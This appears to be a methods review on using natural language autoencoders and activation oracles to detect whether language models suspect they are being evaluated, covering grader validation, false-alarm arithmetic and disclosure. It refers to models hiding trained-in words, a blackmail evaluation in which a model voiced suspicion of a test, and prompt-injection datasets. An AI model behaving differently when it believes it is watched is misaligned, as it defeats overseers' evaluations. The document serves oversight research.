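Researchers tested how much the starting data matters by training NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B on altered guesses. In one run, they added the same sentence, a call for the destruction of Carthage, to every guess. The sentence disappeared from the explanations within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. In another run, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the guesses. 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage after 100 training steps, and 0.6% after 200.

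In a third run, Claude wrote statements that were related to the text but false. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 check the NLA's claims against 1,000 new texts:

| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims that fit the text, after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims that fit the text, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

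The NLA that started from false guesses eventually reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary one, although almost none of its claims were true. One likely reason is that the false guesses usually quoted the last words of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the part of each guess about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67.

A good reconstruction score can't show that the starting data did no harm. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites a similar result from Chalnev, who independently developed a closely related method. Chalnev's explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the training loop worked, not that the descriptions were good.

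The experiment used one small model and 20,000 documents, and even its ordinary NLA was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. The Claude NLAs may therefore depend less on their starting data. But the Carthage results are reassuring only about phrases that carry no information about the activation. If Claude's guesses described every contrived story as a test, those descriptions would help the reconstructor recognize contrived stories, so reinforcement learning would probably leave them in place.

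To check for this, developers can compare how often the guesses mention tests with how often the texts do. A stronger check is to train a second verbalizer on guesses without these mentions and see whether the judge's verdicts change. This takes a lot of compute but is possible. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

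### Changes to the model or the software

Developers often update a model after training a verbalizer for it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* tested the effect of such updates by applying verbalizers trained only on four original open models to twelve altered versions of those models. Each version had light extra training to hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow".

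The chat formatting and the user's message were the same for all three versions of a model, so the hidden word could not be inferred from that text. On those tokens, the explanations named the right word 12–25% of the time and another version's word at most 2.8% of the time. The verbalizers were therefore getting information about the word from the altered models' activations. Heavier retraining could change the activations more, and verbalizers retrained on the altered model can start to miss some information, so verbalizers need to be tested again on known cases after each major update.

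A software error can also make a verbalizer fail. The program multiplies each activation by a fixed factor before inserting it into the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the verbalizer sensitive to this factor. They suggest choosing a factor that makes the inserted vector about as long as the 75th-percentile activation at that layer. Running a few dozen texts on known subjects after every software change would catch a badly wrong setting.

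### Wording an oracle's question

A researcher using an activation oracle also has to choose a question to ask it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw shifts of about 10% in either direction from rewordings as simple as replacing "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?"

The second question suggests its own answer, so an oracle's agreement may be a guess mistaken for a finding. The researchers describe an early version of Opus 4.6 that answered an English prompt in Russian. NLA explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer, without anyone asking about it. If the researchers had asked an oracle whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, a "yes" could have been a plausible guess.

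An open question avoids this problem but may not work at all. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but Qwen almost always recommended walking. Jo then gave an oracle activations from 16 of these responses, taken where Qwen states its recommendation, and changed only the question:

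| Question to the oracle | Oracle answers "walk" |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

From the first question alone, Jo might have concluded that the activations contained no answer, even though they came from the words that gave it. A negative result from an oracle is therefore weak evidence that the answer is absent, unless the same wording has succeeded on a case where the answer is known to be present.

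The third question also forces the oracle to choose when it has no information. To find its default, Jo asked the same question about activations from eight unrelated prompts, on subjects such as recipes and philosophy. The answer was "drive" in 19 of the 23 clear responses, so "walk" is informative, while "drive" is weak evidence. Just before Qwen's recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 10 of the 16 responses (63%), compared with 17% on unrelated prompts. Jo calls these results preliminary because they come from one model, one question and few responses.

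A question about evaluation awareness needs the same two checks. If an oracle outputs "evaluation" for most activations from cake recipes, the same answer for a safety test is weak evidence that the model suspects it is being tested. The order of the options can also affect the answer, so Donnelly and colleagues asked their question in both orders and averaged the results. The layer needs to be chosen with similar care, because it decided whether the hidden-goal audit could succeed. Donnelly and colleagues chose the layers for their probes using labelled transcripts they had set aside.

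### What counts as awareness

The grader has to distinguish "this is a benchmark" from "this has the format of an exam". A benchmark tests AI models, but an exam usually tests people, and a user may want help with one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore don't count "Deliberate pedagogical Nigerian exam answer in progress" as awareness. They also don't count "careful evaluation of multiple sources", where "evaluation" refers to the model's own work. A search for words such as "exam" and "evaluation" would wrongly count both.

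A grader's question can also be too broad. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens* used prompts in which a model guards an access code and an attacker tries to obtain it. The grader had to judge whether each explanation was about the threat. It marked 68–86% of tokens as positive, with a higher rate outside the attack text than inside it, because explanations of a model guarding its code also fit the question. Similarly, a grader that checks whether an explanation is "about testing" will flag a model that is helping a teacher write a quiz.

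The grader agreed with two researchers on 97% of 186 explanations, which leaves about six disagreements. If half of the 186 were innocent and all six errors were false alarms, the false-alarm rate would be 6.5% per explanation. With 50 explanations per transcript and independent errors, the judge would then flag 96% of innocent transcripts. If all six errors were misses, there would be no false alarms. Agreement is therefore useful here only if it is reported separately for positive and negative explanations.

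The Claude Code transcripts provide a better estimate. The judge flagged 2 of 50, which corresponds to a rate *f* per explanation of

1 − (1 − f)⁵⁰ = 0.04, so f ≈ 0.08%

Hand-grading a random sample can't confirm a rate this low. Even with no errors in 186 innocent explanations, the true rate could be as high as 1.6%. Showing that it is at most 0.1% would take about 3,000 innocent explanations without an error. It is more practical to run the judge on many innocent transcripts and have people read every positive explanation, since there should be few.

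Researchers should also decide in advance how accurate a grader has to be. Jo first used fixed text patterns to classify Qwen's recommendations, but rejected them after they disagreed with human labels in 20 of 32 new cases (62.5%). A language model then had to reach 95% agreement to replace them, and it agreed in 62 of 64 cases (97%).

Reading the raw text also helps catch responses that were cut off. In Jo's first run, Qwen seemed to make the car-wash mistake less often when it reasoned at length, but most of the responses with no recommendation had hit a limit of 1,024 tokens before Qwen could answer. With a limit of 4,096, the improvement disappeared. Explanations can be cut off too. The released verbalizers for open models write 130 tokens on average and stop at 150, so they may sometimes stop before mentioning a test.

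### A planted signal

When a grader finds nothing in a set of explanations, there may have been nothing to find, or the grader may have missed something. Sood tested this in the study of opinions under pressure. The grader saw pairs of explanations from runs in which the model gave the same answer. In one run of each pair, the pressure had changed the model's answer, and the grader had to identify that run.

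The grader did very well when Sood added a sentence stating the influence outright. Its accuracy fell substantially when it got only a list of useful words, or no help. Sood also added an unusual word to every explanation from a swayed run and to none of the others. The word separated the two groups perfectly, but the grader was right only 43.0% of the time for the Qwen model and 70.5% for Gemma, compared with 50% for guessing.

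This result counts less against the grader than it seems to, because the strange word had nothing to do with influence. A grader could notice the word and still not know which kind of run it marked. Sood acknowledges that the set-up may partly explain the result. Still, the result shows that a grader can miss a consistent difference between two groups, so its failure to find one is not evidence that the groups are the same.

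To test a judge of evaluation awareness, researchers can take explanations from innocent transcripts and add a sentence expressing evaluation awareness to some of them, written in the verbalizer's style. Some of these sentences should be obvious ("the assistant suspects a safety test") and others subtle ("the situation feels staged for the assistant's benefit"). Researchers should also include decoys about exams and software tests.

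The results help locate an error. Let *v* be the chance that the verbalizer reports the state at a token where it is present, g₁ the share of planted reports that the grader flags, and g₀ the share of innocent explanations that it flags. The rate of positive explanations at tokens with the state is then

r = v·g₁ + (1 − v)·g₀, so v = (r − g₀) / (g₁ − g₀)

Suppose the judge flags 6% of explanations from tokens where the state should be present, and g₀ is 0.1%. If the grader catches 90% of planted reports, *v* is about 7%, and even a perfect grader would barely raise the flag rate. If it catches only 20%, *v* is about 30%, and the grader causes most of the loss. Planted sentences are probably clearer than real reports, so this method tends to overestimate the grader and underestimate the verbalizer.

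### A blank or shuffled explanation

A score can also be high for reasons unrelated to the explanations. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found an example in work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers often describe an SAE feature in words, then give a language model the description and a short text with some tokens marked. The model judges whether the marked tokens fit the description, and the description gets a high score if the model is usually right.

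Chen examined 1,001 such runs on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of language models. The texts with a true match were usually cropped around the token where the feature was most active, so the ninth of 17 tokens was nearly always marked. Answering "yes" whenever that token was marked, without using the description, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

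Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the website's code. When the marks on the non-matching texts were placed at random instead, the rule scored 0.880, and its lead over the language models could have been due to chance. A rule that only counted the marks, and so didn't depend on their reconstructed positions, scored 0.969. The language models rarely followed the position cue in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer, so they didn't seem to be using it. The data made a high score possible without reading, but that doesn't mean the language models got theirs that way.

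Chen tested whether a scorer relies on the description by giving it descriptions of other features. On newly built texts without the position cue, this swap reduced one scorer's correlation with the true activations from 0.331 to 0.013, which shows that it had been using the descriptions.

The same control works for an explanation-based judge. Researchers can shuffle the explanations between transcripts, leave everything else unchanged and run the grader again. A shuffled explanation contains no information about the transcript it is now paired with, so the AUC should fall to about 0.5. If it stays at 0.7, the grader is getting the answer from something else, such as a file name or the order of the cases. This check is most important for graders that also see the transcript, like the second grader in the Mythos 5 analysis.

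Giving the grader a blank explanation measures how often it raises an alarm with nothing to read, but the result can mislead. Chen trained a small scorer that kept only 12% of its score when the descriptions were blank, which suggested that it depended on them heavily. Yet the same kind of scorer, trained without descriptions, reached 83% of the full score. The first scorer had never seen a blank description, so the blanks may have confused it. It kept 31% when the descriptions were shuffled instead. Shuffling is therefore the more reliable control for a grader that normally receives text.

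*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses the wider problem that language models both write and grade the explanations, and that a single score doesn't show which step failed. Its system compares descriptions across three models and results across three scoring methods, then directs human reviewers to the features most worth checking. A developer could similarly run two graders and have people read the explanations that the graders disagree on. People should also read some that the graders agree on, because graders can share errors.

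### Combining 50 gradings into one verdict

The rule that flags a transcript if any of its 50 explanations is positive has a simple formula. If each explanation has a chance *p* of being positive, independently of the others, the chance that the judge flags the transcript is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of explanations. The formula applies both to false alarms and to correct detections:

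| Chance per explanation | Chance of a flag, n = 50 | Chance of a flag, n = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.5% | 22.2% | 63.3% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 5% | 92.3% | almost 100% |

If the model suspects a test but the suspicion is legible at only 1% of its tokens, a judge with a perfect grader flags the transcript 39.5% of the time. A judge whose grader is wrong 1% of the time would also flag 39.5% of transcripts in which the model suspects nothing.

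False alarms are unlikely to be independent. A transcript about designing a benchmark may produce many, and one about gardening none. For the same average error rate, the judge flags fewer innocent transcripts when its errors cluster like this. If the average is 1% but all the errors fall in 2% of the transcripts, the judge can't flag more than 2%. The formula therefore gives an upper limit when error rates vary between transcripts. Clustering also makes results depend heavily on the choice of controls, because a control group with no conversations about testing will leave out most of the false alarms.

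### Why the blackmail reading was low

On the blackmail evaluation, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the NLA-based judge flagged. The transcripts with written suspicion should have been the easiest to flag. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute the result to sampling, since the responses run to several thousand tokens and the written suspicion takes up only a small part.

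The formula shows that this is plausible. A 30-token remark in a 3,000-token response makes up 1% of the tokens. A judge that could detect the suspicion only in the remark would flag the transcript 39.5% of the time.

However, this account holds only if the suspicion is legible almost nowhere else. If it were legible in 200 of the 3,000 tokens, the judge would catch it 97% of the time. The researchers also checked the explanations of tokens next to the written remarks and found no sign of awareness there either. They conclude that choosing tokens uniformly has limits, and leave the relationship between written and NLA-measured awareness to future work.

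There are several possible reasons why the explanations next to the remarks don't mention a test. The activations at that layer may mainly represent the next few words. The information may be in the activations but missing from the explanations, since the warm start trains the verbalizer to describe whatever best predicts the next words. Or Opus 4.6 may have stopped considering the possibility of a test after one sentence. A probe or a forced-choice oracle applied to the same tokens could show whether the information is present in the activations.

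Until this is known, a low reading from this judge is weak evidence that a model suspected nothing. If the judge can miss a suspicion a few tokens away from where the model writes it down, it can also miss one that the model never writes down. But the same verbalizer found signs of suspicion in a blackmail transcript that never mentioned a test, so whether a suspicion can be detected doesn't depend only on whether the model writes it down.

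Transcripts in which the model writes down a suspicion are also a convenient test set. In each transcript, researchers can run the verbalizer on every token near the remark and plot the share of positive explanations against distance from the remark. The plot would show how far from the remark the verbalizer can still detect the suspicion, and therefore how many tokens the judge needs to sample.

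### Alternatives to the any-of-50 rule

A count threshold requires several positive explanations. With independent errors, the binomial distribution gives these flag rates for 50 explanations:

| Rule | Innocent transcript, 1% false alarms per explanation | State legible at 2% of tokens | State legible at 10% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 positive | 39.5% | 63.6% | 99.5% |
| At least 2 positives | 8.9% | 26.4% | 96.6% |
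| At least 3 positives | 1.4% | 7.8% | 88.8% |

Requiring three positives nearly eliminates false alarms and still catches most lasting suspicions, but it misses almost all brief ones. The best threshold therefore depends on how long suspicions last, which researchers don't yet know.

The hidden-word results give a more realistic example. In the least favourable case, explanations named the right word at 12% of tokens and a wrong one at 2.8%. With 50 independent explanations, the any-of-50 rule would find the right word almost every time, but it would also report the wrong one 76% of the time. Requiring at least four mentions would find the right word 87% of the time and the wrong one 5%.

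Averaging uses a graded score for each explanation instead of a yes or no. Suppose innocent explanations score 1 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The average of 50 then has a standard deviation of 0.14. One explanation that scores 9 raises the average by only 0.16, which is hard to distinguish from noise. If every explanation scores half a point higher, the average rises by 3.5 standard deviations, which is easy to detect. Averaging is therefore better for detecting a faint suspicion throughout the response, and the any-of-50 rule is better for detecting a strong one that appears once.

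Researchers can also choose tokens that are more likely to be informative. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens* generated 4.7 million explanations, one for every token in its transcripts, to find out which tokens are worth reading. On three of its four datasets, most explanations were unrelated to the threat being studied. Ranking tokens by their place in the conversation usually worked better than using measurements of the model's attention, uncertainty or activations.

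The table shows how often the chosen 5% of tokens produced at least one relevant explanation, as a share of the success rate from reading every token:

| Dataset | Ranked by place in the conversation | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (planted instructions that redirect the model) | 99.5% | 76.1% |
| Hidden words | 95.8% | 59.4% |
| Attacks on an access code | 100% | 100% |

On the fourth dataset, which contains lies, ranking reached 81.3% because the evidence was spread throughout the conversation. Requiring three relevant explanations lowered the first two figures for ranking to 78.5% and 56.8%.

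These transcripts were short, with medians of 74 to 264 tokens, and the ranking was trained on labelled explanations from the same datasets. The study also measured whether explanations were relevant, not whether they led to correct verdicts. Targeting tokens that often produce true reports of a test may also raise the rate of false ones. Anthropic also targeted tokens when it read only the colon after "Assistant" in transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview, and a false-alarm rate measured on that token doesn't apply to randomly chosen ones.

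Each of these rules has a setting to tune, such as a threshold or the choice of tokens, so researchers should choose between the rules using labelled transcripts that are not in the test set.

### Cost and sample size

A Claude verbalizer writes about 500 tokens per explanation, so 50 explanations per transcript take 25,000 tokens of output. A study of 1,000 transcripts needs 25 million tokens and 50,000 gradings. Explaining every token of a single 10,000-token transcript, roughly the practical limit that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give, would take 5 million tokens. The open-model verbalizers write shorter explanations, which cuts these token counts by about three-quarters.

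With a fixed budget, reading more of each transcript means reading fewer transcripts. The table assumes 50,000 explanations and independent errors:

| Explanations per transcript | Transcripts | State legible at 1% of tokens: caught | Innocent transcripts flagged, at 0.1% per explanation | Margin of error on a 10% flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 39.5% | 4.9% | ±1.9 points |
| 100 | 500 | 63.4% | 9.5% | ±2.6 points |
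| 200 | 250 | 86.6% | 18.1% | ±3.7 points |

Fewer transcripts may be enough to compare two conditions with a large difference, but they make it hard to measure false alarms. Showing a false-alarm rate of 1% or less takes 300 innocent transcripts. At 50 explanations per transcript, these use 7.5 million tokens, not counting the transcripts of interest.

Long transcripts are the hardest case. A suspicion that is legible for only 20 tokens makes up 4% of a 500-token answer but 0.04% of a 50,000-token coding session, so the judge catches it about 87% of the time in the answer and 2% in the session. If the suspicion is legible at 1% of tokens in both, the rule catches it equally often.

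The judge can save money by running a fast method on every token and using the verbalizer only on the most suspicious ones. Linear probes are fast enough for this, but the judge will then never see a suspicion that the probe misses. Measuring an oracle's confidence can also take less computation. Torrielli found that the probability an oracle assigns to its own answer, once adjusted using some labelled cases, takes one generation and measures confidence as well as asking the oracle twenty times.

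### What to disclose

A reader needs the following information to interpret a flag rate from an explanation-based judge:

- The exact versions of the target model and verbalizer, the layer, the reconstruction score, and the source of the warm-start data, including how often that data mentions tests.
- For an oracle, every wording the researchers tried, the order of the options, its answers on unrelated activations, and its success on cases where the answer was certainly present.
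- How the researchers chose tokens, which tokens they excluded, and how long the transcripts were.
- The verbalizer's sampling settings, and how many explanations ended at the length limit.
- The grader's model and full instructions, borderline examples with their gradings, and anything it saw besides the explanation.
- The grader's agreement with people, separately for positive and negative explanations, with the number of each.
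- The share of planted signals that the grader caught, both obvious and subtle, and the judge's score with shuffled explanations.
- The combining rule, the data used to choose it, and any other rules the researchers tried.
- The number of positive explanations in each transcript, so that readers can apply a different threshold.
- The flag rate on innocent transcripts, including some about exams, benchmarks and software tests, with the positive explanations printed in full.
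- The share of transcripts with a written suspicion that the judge flagged.
- The number of transcripts in each condition, with confidence intervals for every rate.
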